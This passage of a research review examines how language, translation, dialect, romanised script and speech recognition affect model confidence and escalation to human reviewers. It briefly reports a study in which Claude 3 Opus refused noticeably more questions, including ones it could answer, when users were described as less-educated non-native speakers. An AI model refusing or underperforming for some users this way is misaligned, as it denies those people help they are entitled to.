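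Recalibration changes how many answers clear a fixed threshold. Once average confidence is close to the true accuracy of 35%, few answers are likely to clear 0.9, so the system will miss fewer errors and send nearly everything to a human reviewer. That is safer for an operator who has been trusting a badly overconfident model, but it doesn't help identify the correct answers that could have skipped review.

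### Escalation can widen an existing gap

Sending the lowest-confidence cases to a person usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed why this can help one group much more than another, and even hurt some groups.

Their argument uses a quantity called the margin. For a right answer, the margin is the model's confidence, on a scale where 0 means complete uncertainty. For a wrong answer, it is the same number with a minus sign. With a threshold of τ, the system acts on right answers with a margin of at least τ and on wrong answers with a margin of −τ or below, and escalates everything in between. Its accuracy on the cases it handles is therefore

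share at or above τ ÷ (share at or above τ + share at or below −τ)

The table applies this to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with the same width (a standard deviation of 1) but different centres.

| Centre of the bell curve | Accuracy with no escalation | Accuracy on handled cases at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
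| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The threshold cuts out the middle of each curve. In the top group, very few errors lie beyond the cut on the left, so nearly all the remaining answers are right. In the bottom group, more errors than right answers lie beyond the cuts, and escalation lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions. Jones and colleagues proved that, for any symmetric margin curve that meets a mild condition on its shape, a stricter threshold improves accuracy if the group's accuracy was at least 50% to begin with and reduces it otherwise.

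The team developed this theory to explain its earlier tests of real models on five datasets of photos, chest X-rays and text. It defined the groups by misleading cues, such as negation words in a sentence pair, which often go with a contradiction but don't prove one. Average accuracy rose with escalation on all five datasets. On the sentence pairs, escalating half of all cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell, which an operator who watched only the average would have missed.

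None of these groups was a language, and the theory only partly fits the language results. The milder pattern, where every group gains but some gain less, matches the results on the Arabic medical questions. The reversal does not appear in Grimbly's data. Accuracy in the African languages was well below 50%, but confidence still ranked answers better than chance for almost every model and language, so selecting answers by confidence still helped a little. The margins on those four-option questions evidently don't follow the symmetric curve that the proof assumes.

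Jones and colleagues tried closing the accuracy gap first, by training models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. Escalation then improved accuracy in every group. This method requires group labels during training. A developer can label Swahili and English text easily enough, but labelling every dialect and mixture is much harder.

### Where the weakness comes from

Much of the accuracy loss is already present before a developer turns a general-purpose model into a decision model. Across the 325 model-language pairs that Du and colleagues studied, language accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss and the base model for 34%. Differences between models built on the same base accounted for only 3%. Of the base model's 34 percentage points, 30 came from particular combinations of base and language, such as Qwen3.8 in Tamil. These percentages describe 25 models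 built on a handful of bases and would differ in another sample.

The base models show the same split before any decision training. Gemma 4 lost 3.9 points in Tamil relative to English, Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 and Qwen3.8 lost 21.4. In the team's own training runs, Qwen3.8 lost 19.6 points in Tamil when trained only on English examples, and still lost 11.9 when the training data included 8,000 Tamil examples. Yet the published decision models built on Qwen3.5 lose only 4.6 points, so their developers found a better training method, which they have not disclosed.

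Developers seem to have more influence over whether confidence matches accuracy. Language explained 42% of the variation in how much overconfidence grew outside English, the base model explained 20%, and differences between models built on the same base explained 22%. Du and colleagues did not run this analysis on AUROC, but if ranking depends on accuracy as strongly as Grimbly's results suggest, the choice of base model probably matters a great deal for ranking too.

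Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies, can raise its confidence. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small models and tested them on the same questions in 42 languages. In one run, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 43.1% to 43.9%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.3% to 7.1%. The tuning data contained no Yoruba, but the model's confidence in Yoruba rose with no gain in accuracy. More Yoruba answers would therefore clear the threshold, including more wrong ones.

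The team found that label smoothing partly fixes the problem without any extra data in the weaker languages. During training, it takes a small part of the target probability from the right label and spreads it equally across all the labels. In the worst case, tuning had raised the ECE of Gemma 2 2B from 5.1% to 31.7%. With smoothing, the ECE was 4.4%, and accuracy was almost the same.

Instruction tuning is a less convincing explanation for poor ranking. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of models from five families in seven languages. Tuning generally worsened calibration but improved ranking when confidence was measured by token probabilities or agreement among samples. They also found that calibration still differed between languages after adjusting for accuracy, so difficulty alone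 does not explain those differences.

Some of the problem may arise in the last steps of the model's computation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces the probabilities. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families and found that AUROC was 6 to 16 points higher for English in all of them. They then attached the output step to each earlier layer and measured the probability that layer gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a little earlier, from about layer 24 of 32, and then got worse.

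Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and that training mostly on English reshapes the last layers to suit English output. This is plausible, and the models with the most English-centred training have the largest calibration gaps. But the evidence is correlational, because nobody has tested whether changing the training removes the pattern. The test format may also be a problem, since Llama 3 got only 23% of the Chinese questions right. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and hard to explain by a shortage of Chinese text.

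The team's method, the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), puts the finding to use. For each language, it identifies the layers that are better calibrated than the last one and averages their probabilities. The operator can then recalibrate the result. This table shows the effect of the averaging alone:

| Model and test | ECE before | ECE with LACE | AUROC before | AUROC with LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
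| Llama 3, exam questions | 22.4% | 6.0% | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, exam questions | 23.5% | 6.1% | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3, reading comprehension | 17.7% | 7.1% | 0.690 | 0.756 |
| Aya, exam questions | 24.4% | 11.4% | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Aya, reading comprehension | 15.7% | 10.2% | 0.729 | 0.698 |

Unlike Platt scaling, LACE can change the order of answers, because two answers with the same final probability may have had very different probabilities a few layers earlier. LACE improved ranking considerably on the Llama models, but on Aya, which was built for many languages from the start, ranking stayed the same or got slightly worse. LACE also requires a small set of labelled examples in each language and access to the model's internals, which commercial products rarely give.

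If LACE can recover a better ranking from earlier layers, some of the missing information must be inside the model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Asked for the capital of Irion County, a large Llama model answered correctly (Mertzon) in English and German, but named Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. The team trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether each answer was right. Across five tasks, the model's accuracy was much lower in languages such as Bengali and Urdu than in English, but the classifier's AUROC often dropped several times less and was sometimes higher than in English.

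This is the best evidence that a model can be much weaker in a language and still carry a signal of which of its answers are wrong. The comparison makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because an AUROC can only fall to 0.5 before it reaches chance. The classifier was also trained on the same narrow tasks, so it may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. It worked poorly in a new language if its training answers were all in English, so an operator who wants to use the signal in Bengali needs labelled Bengali answers.

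### Asking the model is usually worse

Operators who can't see a model's probabilities often ask it to state its confidence. In the smaller open models that researchers have compared across languages, this tends to give a poorer signal than the probabilities would. Terranova and colleagues found that, of the methods they tried on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the best calibration and stated percentages the worst. The models favoured multiples of five when stating percentages. In free-form answers, however, hedges such as "probably" were slightly better calibrated than average token probability, which partly reflects how fluent the text is.

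Grimbly found that asking a model to state its confidence can give worse calibration than using token probability, depending on the language. On AfriMMLU, both methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23 in English. In the African languages, ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability. Stated confidence was also worse at separating right from wrong answers there, with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. The two methods used different prompts, and in the African languages the models picked the same option under both only 73% of the time, so part of the difference comes from the models giving different answers. But stated confidence still had higher calibration error on questions where the answers matched.

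Frontier models may be different. Fadli and colleagues asked several Claude and GPT models for a probability for each label on one of the Indonesian sentiment datasets. The frontier models' stated confidence gave an AURC of 0.021 to 0.033, compared with 0.066 for the probabilities that Jev returned. This is encouraging for operators who can't access token probabilities. But it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better ranking, because these models were also more accurate than Jev, and fewer errors alone would lower the AURC.

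## What does translation do to a model's confidence?

Most tests of models outside English use items that people or software translated from English, so the gap they measure between languages depends partly on the translator. Operators can also try to narrow the gap by translating each request into English before the model judges it, an approach known as translate-first. This makes the model's confidence much more equal across languages, but it does less to make the answers equally reliable.

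### Tests are easier when a language model translated them

Du and colleagues tested how much the translator matters, using items from XNLI, the sentence-inference test, and Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. Their 25 decision models answered the same items in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by a language model. Average accuracy was higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were individually statistically significant.

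| Accuracy | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average of 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, average of 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

Confidence changed less than accuracy. On the Vietnamese XNLI items, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the language model's translation than on the human one, but average confidence was only 3.6 points higher. The models were overconfident by 8.2 points on the human translation and by 2.4 points on the language model's. An operator who has a language model translate an English test set, which is the cheapest way to get a Vietnamese one, could conclude that a threshold is safe in Vietnamese when it isn't.

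The choice of translator can change which language looks worse. On safety tasks, accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil, but people had translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model had translated the Tamil ones.

Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English wording, which makes it easier for other models than text a person wrote or translated. That is plausible, but some of the human translations may also contain mistakes, which would exaggerate the gap. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it covers only two tests and one translating model. A better check is to use text that speakers wrote themselves, because a Tamil customer's message is not a translation.

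### English keeps its lead when it is the translation

Yao and colleagues ran such a check with InjongoIntent, a dataset of requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages. For 622 of these requests, the dataset also has an English version by a human translator. The team sent both versions to the three commercial products, with 40 possible intents and a threshold of 0.9.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
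|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, African original | 41% | 33% | 48% |
| Coverage, English translation | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| English lead on requests answered correctly in both versions | 28.5 points | 33.4 points | 25.0 points |

These leads are far larger than the average of 8.6 to 11.7 points on MASSIVE, but that average includes languages such as German and Russian, which the models handle well. In Swahili alone, the lead on MASSIVE was 22 to 30 points. The African results may therefore reflect only how weak these products are in African languages, and they don't show that native writing is harder for them than translated text.

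Together, the MASSIVE and InjongoIntent results rule out one explanation for the English lead, that translation makes requests plainer and easier to classify. That effect would help the other languages on MASSIVE and English on InjongoIntent, but English led on both. The size of the lead is less certain, and 31 to 40 human-translated requests per language are too few to rank the 16 languages.

### Translate-first nearly equalises coverage

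As a remedy, Yao and colleagues had gpt-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model, translate all 50,000 non-English MASSIVE requests into English. The three products then judged the translations at the same threshold of 0.9. The English lead shrank to between 0.8 and 1.4 points on commands answered correctly in both English and the other language. Coverage in Javanese on gpt-6-luna rose from 27% to 57%, close to the 59% for English. Khmer still had the lowest coverage on every product, at 45% to 60%.

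MASSIVE's commands were originally in English, and translating them back recovered the original in 18.4% of cases, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. These matches don't seem to explain why the gap narrowed, because it narrowed by about as much when the team left them out, and also in the half of the translations that least resembled the original English.

Translation also helped with the African-language requests, which have no English original to recover. The team had the same model translate 640 requests from each of five languages (Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu). Coverage rose by 18 to 38 points and accuracy by 5 to 22. The benefit is therefore real, at least when requests are short and the translator is good.

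### More automation also means more unseen errors

Selective error in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity's model, and fell slightly on Microsoft's. These changes rest on a few dozen errors per product and may be partly chance. But even a constant error rate produces more missed escalations when the system handles more requests alone:

| Per 1,000 requests at a threshold of 0.9 | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
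|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, handled without a person | 360 | 410 | 480 |
| Swahili translated first, handled without a person | 580 | 720 | 760 |
| Swahili, missed escalations | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Swahili translated first, missed escalations | 41 | 35 | 46 |
| English, missed escalations | 30 | 27 | 28 |

Swahili speakers had fewer missed escalations than English speakers before translation, but they have more after it.

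Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a review. A threshold of 0.9 implies that one mistake is as bad as ten reviews. By that measure, translating 1,000 Swahili requests for gpt-6-luna saves 220 reviews and adds 20 errors, which are equivalent to 200 reviews. On Perplexity's model, translation saves 280 reviews and adds errors equivalent to 270. Both results are close to break-even. On Microsoft's model, translation saves 310 reviews and adds errors equivalent to only 140, a clear gain.

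Coverage is also less equal when every language has to meet the same error rate. Yao and colleagues refitted the thresholds on the translated requests, aiming at a selective error of 5% in each language:

| English lead in coverage at a 5% error target | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
| Translated requests | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

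Translation clearly raised the other languages' coverage on the Microsoft and Perplexity products. On gpt-6-luna, coverage rose by an average of 3.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

The two results probably differ because the model is almost as confident about a translated request as about one originally written in English. Accuracy doesn't recover as fully, because some translations are wrong or unclear. After translation, average accuracy for the other languages was still 2 to 3 points below English. Keeping errors at 5% therefore requires a stricter threshold than for English, which loses some of the gained coverage.

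### When does translating help?

Translating first helps if the translator understands the language sufficiently better than the judging model does. Suppose that a share f of the translations keep their meaning, that the model is right on a share a of those, and that it is right on a smaller share g of the garbled ones. Then

accuracy after translation = f × a + (1 − f) × g

In an invented example, a model is right 85% of the time when a translation keeps the original meaning (a) and 45% of the time when it doesn't (g). If the model is right 80% of the time in the original language, translation improves its accuracy only when more than 87.5% of the translations keep their meaning. If it is right 50% of the time, the threshold is 12.5%. A fairly good translator can therefore harm a model that reads the original language well, even though a poor one can help a model that barely reads it.

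Fadli and colleagues found this pattern in Indonesia. They used a small version of NLLB-200, an open translation model, to translate sentences from regional languages into Indonesian before Jev classified them. Accuracy fell in 6 of 13 language versions. The exception was Buginese, where accuracy rose by 11.7 points even though its translations were the worst of all. Jev had been so weak in Buginese that even a bad translation helped. The gain was still far smaller than the 37.2 points from using the original, human-written Indonesian sentences. The six losses come from a descriptive analysis without correction for multiple tests, and a larger translation model might have avoided some of them.

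The results for the commercial products fit the same explanation. Translation raised average accuracy outside English by 5 points for Microsoft's model, which had been weak in several languages, but by only 2 for gpt-6-luna. In Burmese, Microsoft's model was right 58% of the time on the original requests and at least 74% on the translations.

Grimbly used NLLB-200 to translate the AfriMMLU exam questions into English for eight open models. Accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06. When questions were matched for difficulty in English, translation cut English's lead in AUROC by about a quarter, from 0.18 to 0.14.

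The remaining three quarters of the gap must come from information lost in the human translation, the machine translation or both. Professional translators put the original English questions into languages such as Hausa and Ewe, going through French for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof. A perfect translation back would recreate the English questions and remove the gap entirely. A stronger translator than NLLB-200, which dates from 2022, would probably close more of it.

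### A fluent mistranslation can hide the warning

When a model reads an unfamiliar Swahili phrase directly, its confidence may drop because the wording doesn't clearly match any option. If the message is translated first, the translator has to write something, usually in fluent English. When it turns a request to stop a payment into "check my payment", the judging model gets a clear, ordinary message and can be highly confident in the wrong answer, because the translation has removed the odd wording that might have sent the case to a person.

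The judging model's confidence doesn't account for translation errors. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time when the translation keeps the original meaning and always wrong when it doesn't. If 92% of translations keep the meaning, the chance of a right answer is 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.89. But the model reports 0.97, so a system with an escalation threshold of 0.9 acts on a case it should have escalated.

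Such errors were common in somewhat older models. Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, studied systems that translate a question into English, reason about it and translate the answer back. A language model rated 65% of GPT-4o-mini's translations into English as faithful, and 40% of those by the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Some faults were easy to spot, such as missing question text or words left in the original script. Others can leave the question readable. About 14% of GPT-4o-mini's translations changed an action or condition, replaced a person or object, mistranslated a local term or added invented content.

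One Chinese test question asked whether *tangren*, delicate figures made from melted sugar, break more easily than clay ones. The English translation called them "candy figurines", and the model answered that clay was more fragile.

At worst, the translation is fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can make a translation much worse, and both are common in customers' messages.

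Older evidence suggests that a translation model's own confidence is an unreliable way to catch bad translations. For *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022), annotators marked the words in 200 Chinese-to-English translations as right or wrong. The model had given a high probability to about 36% of the wrong words and a low one to about 25% of the right words. Current models may do better, but an operator would have to test that in each language.

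No study seems to have directly measured how often mistranslation turns a hesitant answer into a confident wrong one. Bilingual readers would need to mark the translations that changed the meaning, and researchers would then need to compare the model's confidence on those requests before and after translation. The closest evidence is the rise in missed escalations in Swahili, but the judging model may have made some of those errors on accurate translations.

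There is also some evidence that the danger is limited for short commands. For all three products, the highest selective error in any language was slightly lower after translation, at 6.4% to 7.8%. Longer messages give a translator more chances to make mistakes. In a task like XNLI, a single mistranslated "not" could reverse the answer.

One precaution is to keep the original request next to its translation. When Mazumder and colleagues included the original question with the English reasoning in the system's last step, the system corrected its answer about the sugar figures. Results improved clearly in 18 of 30 model-test combinations and showed no clear change in 10. The extra text can also mislead a model. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 3.7 points on one multiple-choice commonsense test. The study did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether the original text would also restore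 the missing doubt.

### Reasoning in English without translating the question

An operator can also leave the request in its original language and tell the model to reason in English. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of estimating a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. Reasoning in English substantially improved the estimates for questions in low-resource languages and closed the gap with high-resource ones. The team concludes that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages, and that their weakness is in writing those languages.

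That may be true of models that write out long reasoning, but it can't explain the gaps described so far. The models that Grimbly tested with token probabilities only had to pick an option letter after an English prompt. The commercial decision products return probabilities for a list of options and don't write in the user's language either. English had a large lead in both cases, so the models must have had trouble reading the questions. Grimbly also points out that the 22-language study holds accuracy fixed only within each language, so its comparisons between languages may still reflect how hard the questions were.

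For escalation, reasoning in English has an advantage over translating first, because the model still has the original wording when it answers. But it is slower and more expensive than a single-step decision, and a product such as Jev, which returns probabilities without generating text, can't do it.

Alfarano and colleagues also found that token probabilities were a better source of confidence in smaller models, while stated confidence was better in larger ones. This may explain why stated confidence did so badly in the open models that Grimbly tested and so well in the Claude and GPT models on Indonesian sentiment. An operator who replaces a small model with a large one should therefore compare the two sources again in each language before reusing the old setup.

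## Are dialects, non-native phrasing and mixed-language messages escalated less reliably?

Dialects, non-native phrasing and mixed-language messages are probably escalated less reliably, but hardly anyone has measured this. Most studies of variation within a language report accuracy, or how often a model changes its decision when the wording changes. Neither figure shows whether the wrong answers would have reached a human reviewer.

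The most useful exception is a study of health messages in Indian languages, which reports errors in enough detail to work out which messages a nurse would have seen.

### Romanised messages look vague to the models

Many speakers of Indian languages type them in Roman script (the Latin alphabet). *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examines a sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to an Indian maternal-health nonprofit. The messages are in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Roman script, so a test on native script alone would have missed most of the messages in those two languages.

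Annotators and eight language models labelled each message "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". Every model did worst on Roman script. The five strongest models scored an average of 1 to 8 points lower on Roman script than on native script, measured by weighted F1, a combined score for the three labels. In Nepali, the gap reached 24 points for one model. The table averages the errors of four of the strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek-V3).

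| | English | Native script | Roman script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labelled "non-emergency" | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergencies labelled "emergency" | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The team didn't pass any messages to staff, so the effect on escalation depends on what an operator does with messages labelled "insufficient information". If a nurse reads everything except the messages labelled "non-emergency", the main problem in Roman script is needless escalation, because the nurse gets 33% of the routine messages, against 17% in native script. Missed emergencies are rarer in Roman script, at 15% against 21%. If the software instead answers the "insufficient information" messages with an automatic question, the nurse at first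 sees only about two-thirds of the emergencies in either script. The remaining emergencies in Roman script are more likely than those in native script to depend on whether the user replies.

This makes the study's best-known figure hard to interpret. Khullar and colleagues project nearly 2 million additional errors at this one nonprofit. They multiplied the 41 million people the nonprofit has reached by the share of messages in Roman script (56%) and the average performance penalty (8.6%). The projection assumes one message per person and counts a diet question mislabelled as vague the same as a missed emergency.

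The models overused the label "insufficient information". Annotators applied it to 2.4% of the messages, but GPT-4o applied it to 24% and Qwen3-80B to 16%. One user asked in romanised Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month ("8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye"). GPT-4o labelled this "insufficient information", even though its explanation correctly described the message as a general inquiry. It labelled a similar English request as a non-emergency.

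People may send different kinds of messages in each script, which could explain some of the gap. To control for this, the team had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts of each language. Across five models, scores still averaged 5.4 points lower in Roman script. Converting the real Roman-script messages to native script also recovered most of the loss, raising Qwen3-80B's score from 70.5 to 78.0.

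Khullar and colleagues then used "insufficient information" as a warning sign. Whenever a model gave that label, it made a second pass, rewriting the message in native script and reasoning step by step before choosing again. On Roman-script messages, the share of emergencies that GPT-4o recognised rose from 64.3% to 69.3%, and Qwen3-80B's share rose from 63.9% to 71.5%. When every message got a second pass, GPT-4o's share fell to 51.7%. The system still accepts every "non-emergency" label as final, so the 15% or so of emergencies with that label never get a second pass. The second pass is also done by the same model, not by a nurse.

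Disagreement between models could also trigger escalation. All the models agreed on 57% of Roman-script messages, compared with 67% in native script and 68% in English. A system that escalated every disagreement would send reviewers 43% of Roman-script messages and about a third of the others. The study does not report how often the unanimous answers were wrong, so it is unclear how many errors such a system would miss.

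### Mixing languages can lower accuracy or raise it

Code-switching can lower or raise a model's accuracy, depending on the main language of the sentence and the language of the inserted words. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, replaced nouns in English test questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones, and all eight models became less accurate. Llama 70B fell from 70% to 66–67%, and Llama 8B fell from 59% to 48–52%. Inserting English words into text in other languages often raised accuracy. Mistral 7B, which is weak in Arabic, rose from 35% to 48% when the Arabic questions contained some English.

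The paper describes models as growing "more confident" when they see English words, but it measures only accuracy. A model might recognise the English words, become confident and still misread the sentence around them.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, tested 16 kinds of mixed text, some of it romanised. Scores on hard factual questions in English fell by about 11% on average when the questions were changed to mix languages. GPT-4.1 scored 40.1 in English and 36.8 on the mixed versions. With scores this low, a good escalation system would send most of the questions to a person in either form. This study did not measure confidence either, so we can't tell from it whether a real system would do so. In both benchmarks, language models wrote the mixed text, which may differ from what customers type.

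These results suggest that a single threshold for "mixed" messages would be unwise. English banking terms may make a Hindi sentence easier for a model, while a few Hindi nouns may make an English sentence harder.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open content moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful sentences and harmless ones that look similar. The more capable systems were better at ranking harmful sentences above harmless ones in nine languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so no threshold can separate harmful from harmless sentences well in those two. Most safety tests contain no mixed-language text, according to the paper.

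### How African American English comes to look toxic

The problem starts with the people who label the training data. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study which found that features of African American English correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. A later study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

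A classifier trained on such labels learns that the dialect's words and grammar predict toxicity. In the 2019 study, the models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Another team trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same bias in all five.

The training data also contain too few harmless examples to correct the mistake. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found the dialect in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four hate-speech systems that suggests how much such examples matter. The systems were right on only 18% to 40% of sentences in which speakers used a reclaimed slur harmlessly. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Swearing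 for emphasis is common in ordinary text, so a classifier can learn that it is usually harmless.

The type of escalation failure depends on the post's score. In TSPA's moderation example, the system would remove a harmless post in African American English without review if it scored 0.995. That is a missed escalation, although people usually describe the problem as over-flagging. If the post scored 0.85, it would go to a reviewer, who could correct the error after a delay. Review helps only if the reviewer understands the dialect better than the original annotators did.

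Raising the thresholds for the dialect would reduce wrongful removals but, as Sabadin and colleagues warn, would also leave its speakers less protected from abuse.

Most of this research is several years old, but newer models still treat African American English differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared how six open models labeled the sentiment of 17,479 tweets in the dialect and of standard English versions written by a Gemini model. Depending on the model, the labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. Rewriting can change a tweet's meaning, so the researchers repeated the comparison on tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back. For Gemma 3, agreement rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so poor rewriting doesn't explain most of the difference.

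The study shows that the labels changed, but not which label was right or how confident the model was. The changes could still affect escalation directly. A company that sends customers to a person when their messages are labeled negative would treat some complaints differently depending on the dialect, though it is unclear whether speakers of African American English would reach a person more or less often. Tests of learned deferral rules on this dialect come closer to answering that.

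### Typos, tone and weaker English

Medical chatbots escalate by telling patients to see a clinician. When a chatbot tells a patient who should see a clinician to manage at home instead, it has missed an escalation.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. Their changes included typos and extra spaces, partly to represent patients with limited English. The table shows how much more the advice changed, in percentage points, than it did when the original message was run again.

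| Alteration | Self-care advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home | Wrongly not told to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in this part of the study, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed escalations.

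The results are weaker evidence about non-native writers than the study's aims suggest. Of these alterations, typos most resemble how a learner might write, and they caused the fewest wrong recommendations. Extra spaces look more like a formatting fault than a sign of second-language writing. None of the alterations resembles a sentence like "I have this problem since two days", which has unusual grammar but correct spelling. The study also used a language model to sort the recommendations, which may have added errors.

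*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten physicians with five models on similar cases, with changes of tone and gender. On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by almost 16.

Rewriting a message might change what a sensible doctor would recommend, so the team also looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points across all the changes and Qwen2.5 lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' scores held steady partly because this comparison excludes the cases where their majority changed. That exclusion doesn't explain the models' losses, which show that a model can change its advice when most doctors don't change theirs.

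The earlier study found missed escalations, but its error measure counted only changes towards less care, so it could not have detected needless escalations. In the later study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. The two studies may therefore seem to disagree only because the earlier one measured errors in one direction. An operator should expect both errors and count them separately.

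Models can also perform worse when they are told that a user is not a native English speaker, even if the question is in standard English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models by placing a short biography of the user before each question. On a test of common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It sometimes refused questions that it answered correctly for other users. An operator that sends refusals to staff will therefore get more needless escalations from these users, and one that doesn't will leave more of their questions unanswered.

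Non-native or dialect phrasing can affect a model differently from a stated biography. When Haq and Saldías compared the two on newer, smaller models, stating that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing the instruction in African American English or Singapore English reduced them almost to zero. A system that escalates to a human when the model refuses would therefore escalate less often for dialect speakers. The test changed only one line of the prompt and used invented dialect ("Yo, I'ma need some help"), so the effect may be weaker in real messages.

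### A speech recogniser can hide its own errors

On a phone line or voice assistant, a speech recogniser usually turns the words into text before another model decides what to do. The recogniser makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 test of five commercial recognisers in which the average word error rate was 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems are much more accurate, but large gaps remain. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), a small open recogniser had a word error rate of 11.0% for Black speakers and 3.0% for white speakers, while the rates for a larger one from another developer were 12.1% and 7.6%.

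A speech recogniser's confidence scores may not reliably catch these errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which an operator could not know in advance, the scores missed about half of the errors, and about half of the words they flagged were correct. Words that the recogniser left out had no confidence score.

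The study did not compare accents, but unequal error rates alone are enough to produce unequal escalation. Suppose a confidence check catches half of the errors for everyone. With word error rates of 11% for Black speakers and 3% for white speakers, it would miss about 55 and 15 wrong words per 1,000, respectively. The real difference may be larger, since earlier research cited by Kuhn and colleagues suggests that confidence becomes less reliable as accuracy falls.

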